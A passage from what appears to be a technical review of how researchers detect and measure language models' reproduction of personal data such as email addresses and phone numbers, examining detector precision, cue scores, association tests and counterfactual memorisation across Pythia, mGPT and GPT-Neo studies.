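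They also studied redundancy, meaning how much of a text a reader could lose and still understand it. They inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled tokens in the 32-token prefixes and measured how far the scores fell. With 16 tokens changed, the 12B model's scores fell by 0.16 for strings they classed as low in redundancy and by 0.08 for the rest. They report that about 79% of memorised strings were low in redundancy.

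Replacing 30 of the 32 tokens lowered the scores of memorised strings by 0.6 and those of the others by only 0.01. The other strings already scored close to zero and had little room to fall, which makes the contrast less striking. The drop for memorised strings still shows that their continuations depend heavily on the exact prefix, which fits the idea that an odd prompt acts as an index entry.

The 79% is harder to use, because it is unclear which strings it refers to. The printed formula is

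redundancy = 1 − (1 / log₂ V) × Σ p × log₂ p

where V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the share of each token. The sum is never positive, so the formula gives higher values to more varied text, which is the reverse of redundancy. For a 32-token prefix and Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it can only produce values between 1 and about 1.32. Zhang and colleagues report averages between 4.0 and 4.45. Their abstract adds to the confusion by concluding that more redundant content is more memorable, directly after reporting that most memorised strings have low redundancy.

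The reported values would fit the plain entropy of the prefix, −Σ p × log₂ p, which measures variety and reaches its maximum of 5 bits when all 32 tokens differ. If they are plain entropy, the labels are reversed and the 79% are the more repetitive strings. This would agree with Duan and colleagues' finding that models memorise simple strings more easily. It would also explain why the average rises from 4.15 in the smallest Pythia model to 4.45 in the largest, since larger models reproduce more of the rare text that follows no simple pattern. It would not explain why damage should affect repetitive prefixes more than varied ones, so the question stays open until someone recalculates the figures.

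## Detecting personal data in reproduced text

Researchers look for personal data in reproduced text with detectors, programs that search for email addresses, phone numbers, names and similar items. Duplicate counts, template checks and compression ratios describe a string's form, so they don't show whether it contains anyone's details. Developers also run detectors on training data to remove personal details, and most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from that use.

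### Patterns and rules

The simplest detector is a regular expression, a pattern that describes the form of a piece of text. An expression for North American phone numbers might match three digits, three more and then four, with optional brackets, dots or hyphens between them. It would match "214-555-0142", but because the punctuation is optional, it would also match any run of ten digits.

Patterns used to detect personal data can also match text that contains none. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced a set of detectors known as WIMBD and lists some of their false matches in ten large text collections. The phone pattern matched timestamps, barcodes and property reference numbers. The pattern for IP addresses, which identify devices on a network, is four numbers separated by dots, so it also matched software versions and the section numbers of technical standards. In the Pile, the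 email pattern matched citation keys that put an @ sign before an author's name.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tightened WIMBD's patterns and added rules that examine each match and the text just before it. They call their detectors R&R, for "regexes and rules". A phone number has to pass all of these checks:

| Check | What it removes | What it could remove by mistake |
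|---|---|---|
| No further digit follows | The first ten digits of a longer number | A number typed without a space before its extension |
| The area code and the exchange code (the next three digits) are valid | Unix timestamps, which start with 1 until 2033 | A real number with a typing error |
| None of 22 terms, such as "ISBN", "serial", "patent" and "grant", appears in the previous 20 characters | Book numbers, part numbers, award numbers | "Ring Grant on 214-555-0142" |
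| At least a tenth of the previous 50 characters are letters | Map coordinates and columns of figures | A bare column of phone numbers |
| The number is not a known placeholder | 123-456-7890, the first ten digits of pi | Very little |

The last column is inferred from the published rules, and the example with Grant assumes that the program ignores capital letters. Subramani, Ghate and Diab did not measure how many real numbers their rules discard. The patterns also cover only phone numbers in the US and Canadian format, which excludes most of the world's phone numbers.

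Area codes and exchange codes can't start with 0 or 1, but 64% of random ten-digit numbers satisfy both conditions (0.8 × 0.8), so this check removes only 36% of them. For the rest, the detector must rely on its list of area codes in use and on the surrounding words.

### Finding names, and what it costs

Names follow no fixed pattern, so finding them requires named-entity recognition. Developers train a model on text where the names of people, places and organisations have been marked by hand, and the model learns to label words from their context. It can then treat "Grant" as a person in "Grant rang the surgery" and as money in "the grant ran out". Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines such a model with patterns, context words and checksums.

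Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, ran Presidio and a set of plain regular expressions over the Pile and C4, a large collection of filtered web pages. They then checked 200 detections of each type from C4 by hand. The table gives each method's precision, the share of detections that were correct:

| Type | Presidio | Regular expressions |
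|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.0% | 74.5% |
| IBAN (international bank account number) | 98.5% | 7.5% |
| Phone number | 95.5% | 67.5% |
| Name | 52.0% | Not attempted |
| IP address | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Credit card number | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| US social security number | 0% | 0% |

The IBAN result shows the value of a good checksum. Two digits of every IBAN depend on the rest of it, so a random string passes the check only about once in 97 tries. The plain expressions did not include this check. Credit card numbers have a single check digit, which a random number passes one time in ten. This may partly explain why even Presidio's card detections were nearly all wrong. Presidio scored poorly on IP addresses because it often labelled a single colon as an IP address.

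Presidio is much slower than regular expressions. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) timed both on 100 synthetic résumés that averaged 523 characters. Regular expressions took 0.20 milliseconds per résumé and caught 88.9% of the personal details, missing only referees' names. Presidio took 37.59 milliseconds and caught everything, as did a design that used a model only for names and took 13.48 milliseconds. The perfect scores are weak evidence about real documents, because every résumé had the same layout and the referee's name came from a list of five. The researchers also had to add a list of exceptions because the model read the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

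*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) reports that Presidio found 91% of the personal data in clinical notes, but only 61% of what it flagged was personal (its precision). It processed 4,931 words a second. BERT, a small language model, scored 99% on both measures at 2,048 words a second. A general model with 72 billion parameters had 80% precision and processed only 8 words a second, so a larger model isn't necessarily a better detector.

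Newer detectors have mostly improved on names and addresses. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that uses context to find personal data. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) evaluated the model on 32 benchmarks. The model beat Presidio on every benchmark with labelled personal data, by 0.12 to 0.42 in F1 score, but failed on text in non-Latin scripts.

The detection tool Presidio is much slower than regular expressions, but it can process a whole training set. At the speeds Yashwant and colleagues measured, it would take almost two years to read the 800-gigabyte Pile on one processor core, while regular expressions would take three and a half days. A thousand cores would cut Presidio's time to less than a day. In 2023, Subramani, Ghate and Diab rejected tools like Presidio as "infeasibly slow" for training data, although they did run Presidio on the whole Pile.

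Speed matters even less for sorting text that a model has already reproduced. Presidio would need less than a day on a single core to process the roughly 1.87 million strings that Prashanth and colleagues sorted for the 12B model. Missing context is the greater difficulty, because 32 tokens often don't include the word "telephone" or the owner's name. The detector therefore needs to read the prefix as well, but the researcher should count only the personal data it finds in the continuation.

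### How many of the phone numbers are real

To test R&R, Subramani, Ghate and Diab ran it and WIMBD over the Pile and checked 250 detections by hand for each detector. R&R has four detectors and WIMBD has three, which makes 1,750 detections in total. Of the 1,000 from R&R, 483 were correct. The researchers then estimated how many correct detections the whole Pile contains. Dividing their estimates by the total detections gives the precision for each type:

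| Type | Detections in the Pile | Expected to be correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| Phone numbers with the +1 country code | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

These percentages differ from the raw results of the hand check, in which 24% of the phone numbers and 32% of those with a country code were correct. The researchers drew their sample from five kinds of source, such as academic text and dialogue, and presumably weighted the results by how many detections each kind contributes to the Pile.

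Ten digits alone are poor evidence of a phone number. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, and the largest signed number that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2147483647. Read as a phone number, it has a Dallas area code, 214, and a valid exchange code. Subramani, Ghate and Diab give this constant as an example of a false detection. Their published rules exclude it, so they may have added it to the list of placeholders after the check, but such a list removes only the constants that someone has already noticed.

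The number 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, appears in a lot of code, so even a small model can probably reproduce it. It also looks like a Dallas phone number, with the area code 214, and would be wrongly counted as a memorised one unless someone checks the matches.

A claim that a model memorised 1,000 phone numbers is hard to interpret without knowing the detector's precision. If the precision is 22%, as on the Pile as a whole, about 220 of them would be real. This estimate assumes that the detector is equally precise on reproduced text, which is doubtful because models readily reproduce code and numeric lists.

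Suppose a detector flags 1,000 numbers in the training data as phone numbers, but only 220 are phone numbers and the other 780 are constants, serial numbers and similar strings. If the model reproduces 4% of the phone numbers and 20% of the others, the detector will count about 165 "memorised phone numbers", of which only 9 are phone numbers. Its precision has fallen from 22% to about 5%, although the detector hasn't changed. The 20% is made up, but the example shows why researchers need to check a sample of the reproduced strings rather than rely on the detector's precision on the training data.

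Hand checks can also disagree. WIMBD's developers checked 100 of its phone detections in the Pile, judged 65% of them correct and estimated that the Pile holds 38 million phone numbers. Subramani, Ghate and Diab checked the same detector on the same collection and found almost none of its detections correct. Their own estimate, including numbers with a country code, is about 307,000. The two teams' estimates for IP addresses are within 10% of each other.

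Different samples and different standards of proof could have contributed to the gap. R&R's rules discard tens of millions of real phone numbers if the first team was right, and almost none if the second was. Neither team measured recall, the share of real phone numbers that a detector finds, because that would have meant reading large amounts of unflagged text.

The amount of evidence required to label something as personal data matters for other identifiers too. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) relabelled a public benchmark under a rule that an ambiguous number needs support from its context. They removed labels like the one in this invented example, where "KT4071835" in "Don't forget to bring your KT4071835!" is labelled as a passport number though nothing in the sentence refers to a passport. In five categories, including passport and credit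 card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the examples labelled positive in either set were positive only in the original set. When two language models judged a sample of these disputed cases, their judgements matched the new labels only about 70% of the time, so the stricter rule isn't obviously right either.

### The 483 strings in Pythia

Subramani, Ghate and Diab tested Pythia on the 483 correct detections. For each one, they prompted the model with up to 80 tokens of the text before it in the Pile and used greedy decoding. The model had to produce only the address or number, which is usually much shorter than the 32-token continuation in Biderman and colleagues' test, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

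They scored the output s₁ against the true string s₂ with a measure that they call ParrotScore:

ParrotScore(s₁, s₂) = 1 − (Levenshtein distance between s₁ and s₂) / (length of s₂)

Here the Levenshtein distance counts single-character changes. If the output is longer than the true string, the score uses only the output's best-matching stretch. A score of 1 means the model reproduced the whole string.

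Like Biderman and colleagues' memorisation score, ParrotScore can be high when the private part is wrong. If the true address is "orrell@example.org" and the model writes "bishop@example.org", 6 of the 18 characters differ, so the output scores 0.67. Subramani, Ghate and Diab report an average above 0.3 on email addresses for every model, and an average of 0.34 across all types of personal data for the 6.9B model with a ten-token prompt. They take the second figure as a sign of rampant memorisation, but they give no scores for addresses that the model had never trained on, so some of the 0.34 may come from common domains and punctuation.

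The rates of exact reproduction are more informative. The counts below are reconstructed from the percentages printed in the paper. They match every printed figure and add up to 483 strings.

| Model | Email addresses (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 61) | Phone numbers with +1 (of 81) | All (of 483) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 (2.3%) | 6 (4.7%) | 1 (1.6%) | 1 (1.2%) | 13 (2.7%) |
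| 410M | 18 (8.4%) | 9 (7.1%) | 3 (4.9%) | 2 (2.5%) | 32 (6.6%) |
| 1B | 27 (12.6%) | 10 (7.9%) | 2 (3.3%) | 1 (1.2%) | 40 (8.3%) |
| 1.4B | 35 (16.4%) | 15 (11.8%) | 2 (3.3%) | 1 (1.2%) | 53 (11.0%) |
| 2.8B | 42 (19.6%) | 18 (14.2%) | 1 (1.6%) | 1 (1.2%) | 62 (12.8%) |
| 6.9B | 42 (19.6%) | 18 (14.2%) | 2 (3.3%) | 4 (4.9%) | 66 (13.7%) |

The paper gives the last total as 13.6%. Larger models clearly reproduce more email and IP addresses, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters. The results for phone numbers don't support the same conclusion. The rate for phone numbers without a country code doubles between the two largest models, but only because one model reproduced one number and the other reproduced two. With 2 reproduced out of 61, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 11%.

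The 13.6% rate also depends on the mix of strings. Phone numbers make up 29% of the 483 strings but under 2% of the expected correct detections in the Pile. Weighting the 6.9B model's results by those expected counts raises the overall rate to about 18%. So 13.6%, if anything, understates how often this model reproduces an email address, IP address or phone number that the detectors can find.

It is unclear how many of the 66 strings the model memorised. Subramani, Ghate and Diab did not control for duplicates, although a developer's email address may appear in the licence header of hundreds of files. They also did not control for addresses that a model could guess from the prompt, like Odalys Wrenfield's. Researchers can test for such guessing by checking how much of the answer appears in the prompt.

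The partial matches suggest that some guessing took place. The 6.9B model produced the right domain for 66 of the 214 email addresses but the whole address for only 42. It produced the right area code for 12 of the 61 phone numbers without a country code but the whole number for only 2. A correct domain or area code may simply match one earlier in the prompt.

A valid IP address may also identify nobody, because some addresses are conventions. The address 127.0.0.1 means "this computer" on every machine, and many home routers use 192.168.0.1. R&R's published rules exclude neither. The paper doesn't list the addresses that the models reproduced, but if some were conventional, that would help explain why the 160M model did better on IP addresses than on emails.

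The results over time are also suspicious, because the average ParrotScore of the 6.9B model stayed about the same from step 70,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. A model trained on the standard Pile has processed about 44% of the collection at step 70,000 and about 90% by the end. If most of the 483 strings occurred only once and the model had to train on them to score well, the average should have risen as the model reached the rest of them. The flat average fits better with strings that occur many times or that the model can partly guess. It also seems inconsistent with the abstract, which says that memorisation increases with the amount of training.

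### Contact information in memorised text

Subramani, Ghate and Diab started from personal data and asked how much of it a model reproduces. In *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, a master's thesis at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Leybzon (2024) started from reproduced text and sorted it by type. Leybzon applied the 32-token test to about 1.2 million strings from the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fully trained model reproduced 26,423 of them. Another language model, Llama-3-8B, assigned these to the categories that Carlini and colleagues had devised for GPT-2. Leybzon compared them with a random sample of the tested strings and repeated the experiment with the 6.9B Pythia model.

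| Category | OLMo, random | OLMo, memorised | Pythia, random | Pythia, memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact information | 0.48% | 1.59% | 0.45% | 0.57% |
| Named individuals, outside the news | 10.59% | 2.58% | 9.49% | 0.82% |
| Licences, terms of use, copyright notices | 1.38% | 6.95% | 1.23% | 18.68% |
| Code | 7.15% | 11.05% | 30.92% | 45.07% |
| Promotional content | 32.68% | 51.91% | 6.34% | 5.35% |

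Contact information was more than three times as common in OLMo's memorised text as in the random sample, and Leybzon concludes that models memorise it disproportionately. The Pythia results hardly support this, because the shares of 0.57% and 0.45% correspond to about 28 and 22 strings, a difference that could easily be chance. Leybzon describes the two models' results as nearly identical, which is fair for the timing of memorisation but not for contact information.

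The way Leybzon chose the strings may explain some of the difference. The OLMo strings came from the beginnings of documents, where a directory page is likely to introduce its subject, while the Pythia strings came from random positions. Leybzon found that many of the strings OLMo reproduced throughout most of its training follow a template, such as a business listing in which only the name and address change. Deduplication leaves such pages in the data because no two are identical.

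The labels are also unreliable. Leybzon reports that Llama-3-8B clearly misclassified some of the strings, and none of the four printed examples in the category for Donald Trump's tweets and quotes is by Trump. Errors matter most in rare categories. If the model wrongly labelled 0.3% of all strings as contact information, those errors would account for most of the 0.48% given that label in the random sample.

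Even a correctly labelled string may not contain a private person's details. The two printed examples of contact information are for a school and a bank. The model reproduced the school's contact page with a placeholder in place of the phone number, because the creators of OLMo's training data had masked the personal details they detected.

For both models, text about named individuals was much rarer among the memorised strings than in the random samples. Some of the OLMo examples are placeholder pages that read "Looking for Ines Calloway? Are you Ines Calloway?" and then repeat the name in every sentence (the name here is invented). Once the prompt contains the name, the model only has to copy it, but a named-entity detector would count each of these continuations as a reproduced name.

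### Personal data without a pattern

Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues divide personal information into six classes, and email addresses and phone numbers belong to only one of them. The others include characteristics from birth such as nationality, statuses acquired later such as immunisation, membership of social groups, records such as medical files, and details of a particular time and place. Most of these have no standard format. Take this invented sentence:

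"The only midwife in Marrowby lost her own baby the week the bridge flooded."

Suppose a language model reproduces a sentence about a loss suffered by a midwife in the village of Marrowby, without naming her. A regular expression finds nothing in the sentence, and a named-entity model finds only the village. Yet anyone from Marrowby could identify the midwife and learn about her loss. An R&R count would omit this sentence but include the switchboard number of the hospital where she works.

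Detectors can also miss details that identify someone only in combination. Latanya Sweeney, whose research the 2023 paper cites, concluded that gender, date of birth and postcode together are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. A detector that checks each item separately may flag none of the three. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues found that nearly 3.4% of Presidio's detections in the Pile were within 200 characters of a different type of personal data. That is more than 100 million of the 3.4 billion detections, before allowing for errors.

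Detectors flag too many names. Presidio flagged almost 3.3 billion in the Pile, and even the correctly identified names include those of novelists, politicians and fictional characters. A detector that looks only for names also gives "Odalys Wrenfield won the raffle" and "Odalys Wrenfield moved into the refuge" the same label, although the second is more sensitive.

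## Checking whether the prompt already gave the answer away

A model that completes an email address correctly may have memorised it, or may have built it from a name in the prompt. A detector flags the address either way. Subramani, Ghate and Diab did not separate the two cases when they tested Pythia.

### Memorisation and association

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished memorisation from association. In their terms, a model has memorised an email address if it produces the address when prompted with some passage from its training data. It can associate the address with its owner if it produces the address when given a prompt that an outsider could write, such as "the email address of Ines Calloway is". Association matters more to someone looking for a particular person's address, because they probably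 know the name but not the text before the address in the training data.

They tested GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI family trained on the Pile, on 3,238 addresses from the Enron emails. They left out Enron's own addresses because a model could complete most of them by joining the first name and surname with a dot. These are the results for the 2.7-billion-parameter model:

| Prompt | Correct addresses |
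|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the training data | 285 (8.80%) |
| "the email address of [name] is" | 1 (0.03%) |
| The name, then "[mailto:" | 0 |
| The same, with an "Original Message" line and "From:" in front | 40 (1.24%) |
| The name and the address's domain | 381 (11.77%) |
| No model: a fixed rule applied to the name and domain | 510 (15.75%) |

The rule for a two-word name, which joined the first initial to the surname, outperformed the model. A correct address is therefore hardly evidence of memorisation when the prompt supplies the domain. The "Original Message" line reveals almost nothing about the address, but adding it to the prompt raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 40. Huang and colleagues concluded that the model was relying on memorised sequences, in which that line often came before an address.

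Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with models of up to 20 billion parameters. The largest completed 3.31% of the addresses from the "Original Message" prompt, or 2.09% excluding cases where the training data contained that exact prompt and address. They acknowledge that association can't be fully separated from memorisation, because a model may have to memorise something about a person to link a name with an address.

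### The cue score

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure how much of the answer a prompt contains. Their cue score is

cue = length of the longest common substring of prompt and target / length of target

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of characters that occurs in both texts. Before comparing them, the researchers convert letters to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation. A score of 1 means the prompt contains the whole target.

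For an email address, they drop the ending, such as ".org", and score the part before the @ sign (the local part) and the domain separately. They then average the two scores, weighted by length:

email cue = (local length × local cue + domain length × domain cue) / (local length + domain length)

For a phone number, they keep only the digits. The scores below are for invented examples:

| Prompt | Target | Cue |
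|---|---|---|
| "Ines Calloway, ines.calloway@example.org; Odalys Wrenfield," | odalys.wrenfield@example.org | 1.00 |
| "The email of Odalys Wrenfield is" | odalys.wrenfield@example.org | 0.73 |
| "The email of Odalys Wrenfield is" | kettle77@example.org | 0.13 |
| "Fax 214-555-0143, telephone" | 214-555-0142 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the prompt contains all 15 letters of "odalyswrenfield", but its longest match with "example" is a single letter, so the score is (15 × 1 + 7 × 1/7) / 22 = 0.73. In the last row, the fax and telephone numbers share their first nine digits, so the score is 9/10.

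The phone score depends on where the numbers differ. If the fifth digit differed instead of the last, the longest shared run would be five digits and the score would drop to 0.5, although the model would still have only one digit to work out.

Luo and colleagues then calculate the hit rate, the share of targets that the model reproduces exactly, for prompts with a cue below a chosen threshold τ:

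HR(τ) = hits with cue below τ / all examples with cue below τ

If a model has memorised many addresses, it should still produce some of them when τ is low.

### Results in 32 languages

The researchers collected web pages containing a name, an email address and a phone number from mC4, a public multilingual collection. Their counts by language total 48,753 such sets in 32 languages. They tested two sizes of the multilingual model mGPT and a separate 560-million-parameter model, mGPT2, all trained on mC4. They prompted each model with the 100 tokens before the email address or phone number, and the model generated up to 15 tokens by greedy decoding.

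| Model | Email hit rate | Email cue, hits / misses | Phone hit rate | Phone cue, hits / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 13B | 1.08% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.23% | 0.85 / 0.18 |
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.75% | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.19% | 0.84 / 0.18 |
| mGPT2 560M | 0.23% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.03% | 0.89 / 0.18 |

For emails with a cue below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero. Luo and colleagues found that many prompts that produced phone hits already contained most of the digits, often in a fax number or a neighbouring extension. More than half of the 13B model's phone hits were French, and they attribute this to near-duplicate numbers.

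The model still had to get the remaining digits right. In about half of the languages with phone hits, the average cue score was between 0.90 and 0.92, the score for a number of 10 to 12 digits with only the last digit missing. A model that copied the rest and guessed the last digit at random would be right one time in ten. Comparing the actual success rate with this chance rate would be a better test of memorisation than the cue score alone.

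A few hits also occurred at low cue. For the 13B model, the tables by language include an email hit with a cue of 0.00 and phone hits at 0.20 and 0.33. The statement in the main text that phone hits occur only at high cue isn't quite right.

Two design choices probably made low-cue hits rarer. When a page named several people, the researchers kept it only if one name clearly belonged to the address, for example because it matched the local part. This favours addresses built from names. The 15-token limit could also cut off a long address the model had memorised. Random-looking addresses, which tend to have low cues, are more exposed to this because they usually take more tokens than ordinary names.

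### Names, generic requests and membership inference

Luo and colleagues also tried prompts containing only a name, or a name and one other contact detail. Across six wordings, the 13B model produced 172 correct email addresses, a hit rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most with the owner's name before the @ sign. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and the email address in the prompt always contained the digits.

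English prompts raised the email hit rate to 0.11%. The researchers suspect that the word "email" makes the model more likely to produce Gmail addresses. The word also raises the cue score, because it contains four of the five letters of "gmail". If Odalys Wrenfield's address were at Gmail, the score in the second row of the table would be 0.95 instead of 0.73, although her provider is not given in the prompt.

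Luo and colleagues next asked the models for contact details without naming anyone, with prompts such as "Please list some phone numbers". They generated 20,000 outputs for each language and type of data. The 13B model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. The true positive rates were 0.29% and 0.28%, apparently the shares of generated addresses and numbers that were real. They call this leakage negligible and note that many of the outputs were generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service".

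That is a generous reading of the 2,074 phone numbers. The prompts included at most a country code, so these matches meet the researchers' own low-cue condition. But some could be luck. If one in every 350 numbers the model might plausibly write appeared in the corpus, random digits would match about as often as the model's output did. The researchers don't report how many random numbers in the same formats match the corpus, which would help to settle this.

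Finally, they tried eight methods of membership inference, which means inferring whether a text was in the training data. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a random training text a higher score than a random unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and nearly all the results were between 0.50 and 0.60.

An average like this can hide a few memorised texts. If one training text in 100 stood out perfectly and the methods could only guess about the rest, AUROC would be just 0.505. The results at a strict threshold are more informative. When the methods wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen texts, they caught between 1.3% and 1.7% of the training texts for the 13B model. If one training text in 100 had stood out perfectly, they would have caught about 2%, so very few texts can have stood out clearly.

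### What a high cue leaves open

Luo and colleagues propose claiming that a model has memorised personal data only when the cue is low. This is a sensible rule about evidence, because a correct address at a cue of 0.95 shows little by itself. But a high cue doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised the address. If a programmer's address consists of their name and appears in 3,000 licence headers, a model could easily have memorised it, even though every prompt that includes the name would have a high cue.

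Better evidence for their conclusion comes from 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At any cue threshold, the models completed these about as often as the examples from the training data. If memorisation had contributed much, the models should have completed the training examples more often. The comparison assumes that the models were trained on the sampled pages. If they were trained on only part of mC4, some of the supposed training examples were also unseen, which would make the results for the two groups more alike.

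Tests on the Enron emails, by contrast, suggest some memorisation. When Huang and colleagues repeated the "Original Message" prompt with addresses absent from the training data, accuracy fell from 1.24% to 0.19%. They don't say whether the two sets of addresses were equally guessable, so the drop may not be due to memorisation. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two matched models on the same 100 addresses. The model trained on those addresses recovered 42, while the other recovered 13. Many of the addresses followed naming patterns, so a model can memorise an address even when the prompt strongly cues it.

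Patterns may even help a model to memorise. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that later training on similar-looking personal data can bring out memorisation of strings the model saw earlier, and that this effect accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in its experiments.

A low cue doesn't prove memorisation either, because the score measures only shared characters. A model could derive "peggy" from "Margaret", or convert a Cyrillic name into Latin letters, even though the two forms share almost no characters. The 13B model's email hit with a cue of 0.00 was in Belarusian, which uses Cyrillic, so the model may have converted a name in this way.

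Models can also infer sensitive characteristics that don't appear in the text of the prompt. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.0 Flash classified voters by race from their names and counties. The researcher shuffled first names and surnames within each racial category to create full names that appeared in none of the voter files. Accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point. The model could evidently classify voters without having memorised them individually, but its answers could still reveal a sensitive fact about a real person.

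A correctly guessed email address is also a disclosure. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, count every address that matches the training data as leaked, however the model produced it, because it exposes a real person's contact details. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, defines personal data slightly more narrowly, as a link between a person and a fact that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover. This might exclude an address the model only guessed from a naming pattern.

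Huang and colleagues see less harm in such guesses, since an attacker could apply the pattern without a model. That is reasonable if the attacker already knows the name and the domain, but less reassuring if a chatbot gives Odalys Wrenfield's address at the refuge to someone who didn't know she worked there.

### Whether the result carries over to Pythia

No published study seems to have applied the cue score to Pythia. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* tests Pythia on 10,000 Enron emails, with emails from another collection as a control. However, it measures whole passages rather than addresses.

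The 6.9B Pythia model had a hit rate of 19.6% for email addresses, about 18 times that of the 13B mGPT model. Subramani, Ghate and Diab did not control for duplicates or cues, so the difference needn't mean that Pythia memorises more. But even if cues explained 35 of Pythia's 42 hits, the other seven would be 3.3% of the 214 addresses tested, which is three times mGPT's rate with any cued hits still included.

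The closest direct comparison is with GPT-J-6B, which was also trained on the Pile. Luo and colleagues tested it on Enron addresses and found 333 hits (0.95%). The average cue was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses, a much smaller gap than in mGPT. An average of 0.77 could mean that most hits combined a name with a domain that the prompt didn't contain, or that 80% of the hits had a cue of 0.95 and the other 20% had a cue of 0.05. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, and they don't include hit rates at low cue for this model.

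Phone numbers are more useful for this check because a name contains no digits. Shao and colleagues report that their 20-billion-parameter model, also trained on the Pile, gave the correct number for about 1% of 3,113 people when prompted with the person's name. Some of these may be switchboard numbers that the model would give for anyone at the same company, but the rate is still far above the near-zero result for mGPT.

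Makhlouf and colleagues come closest to a low-cue test of Pythia itself. They prompted models with blank email headers, which had fields such as "From:" and "Subject:" but no names or numbers, and checked the output against the addresses and phone numbers in the Pile's Enron emails. The table shows the average number of different real ones in 5,000 outputs:

| Pythia model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
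|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1 | 3 |
| 160M | 6 | 15 |
| 410M | 88 | 45 |
| 1.4B | 263 | 90 |

About 4.1% of the email addresses the 1.4B model generated were real. Prompts such as "please send an email to" produced only 18 real addresses from the same model. Luo and colleagues' generic requests are more like those prompts than a blank header, so the wording may partly explain their low counts.

Even with a blank header, the model could create its own cue. Each output could be up to 256 tokens long, so the model could write a name in the "From:" line and then build an address from it. To detect this, a researcher would have to calculate the cue from everything before the address, including the model's own output. The phone numbers avoid this problem, but they can still be guessed from shared prefixes. If a company's numbers all begin with the same six digits and 2,000 of the 10,000 possible endings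 are in use, a model that knows the prefix and picks an ending at random will produce a real number one time in five.

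## Comparing the model with one that never saw the string

Template rules and cue scores can suggest that a model could produce a string without memorising it, but they don't show what the model would have produced if it hadn't been trained on that string. Researchers can test this directly by training a second model without the string and comparing the two. Because training is expensive, they have also tried cheaper comparisons, such as using another developer's model or text written after training ended.

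### Training with and without a string

Most measures of memorisation rise with the number of copies of a text, so they mainly pick out familiar phrases, public knowledge and templates. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed counterfactual memorisation to filter these out. For a training text x, the score is

mem(x) = E[ L(A(S), x) ] − E[ L(A(S′), x) ]

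S is a random subset of the training data that contains x, and S′ is one that doesn't. A is the training procedure, so A(S) is a model trained on S, and L measures that model's accuracy on x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs, which is needed because models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

The accuracies below are invented, and give the share of tokens that each group of models predicts correctly:

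| Text left out | Trained with it | Trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "item 41, item 42, item 43, item 44, item 45" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| One of 3,000 copies of a licence paragraph | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| The only copy of the ferryman quotation | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| The only minutes with Tamsin Orrell's number | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| One of 40 newsletters with the same number | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

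The number series scores zero because any competent model can count. The licence paragraph also scores zero, because 2,999 copies remain when one is removed. The phone number in the newsletter scores almost zero for the same reason, even though it is private and easy to extract, because a model trained without one issue can still learn it from the other 39. To avoid this, a researcher would have to leave every text that contains the number out of the training data.

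Comparing accuracy over a whole document can also miss personal data when the document is long. Suppose the minutes run to 500 tokens and the phone number takes up ten of them. If training improves only those ten, accuracy for the whole document can rise by no more than two percentage points. Someone looking for personal data would need to score the number's tokens separately.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the original experiments used 400 trained models. They would have needed more if each model hadn't served in the "with" group for some texts and the "without" group for others. If every subset held half of the data, each text would have about 200 models in each group. Even so, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues could only use models and training sets that were orders of magnitude smaller than modern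 ones.

Most of the high-scoring texts had an unusual form, such as passages in capitals, tables, bullet lists and text in several languages. None of these features makes a text private, so someone still has to read the high-scoring texts to find out whether they contain private information.

### What a model still completes after deletion

A researcher can save money by deleting many strings at once and training a single new model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the researchers reduced the cost further by running several experiments in the same training run. In one of these, they deleted 1,000 strings, each with 25 tokens of prompt and 25 of continuation.

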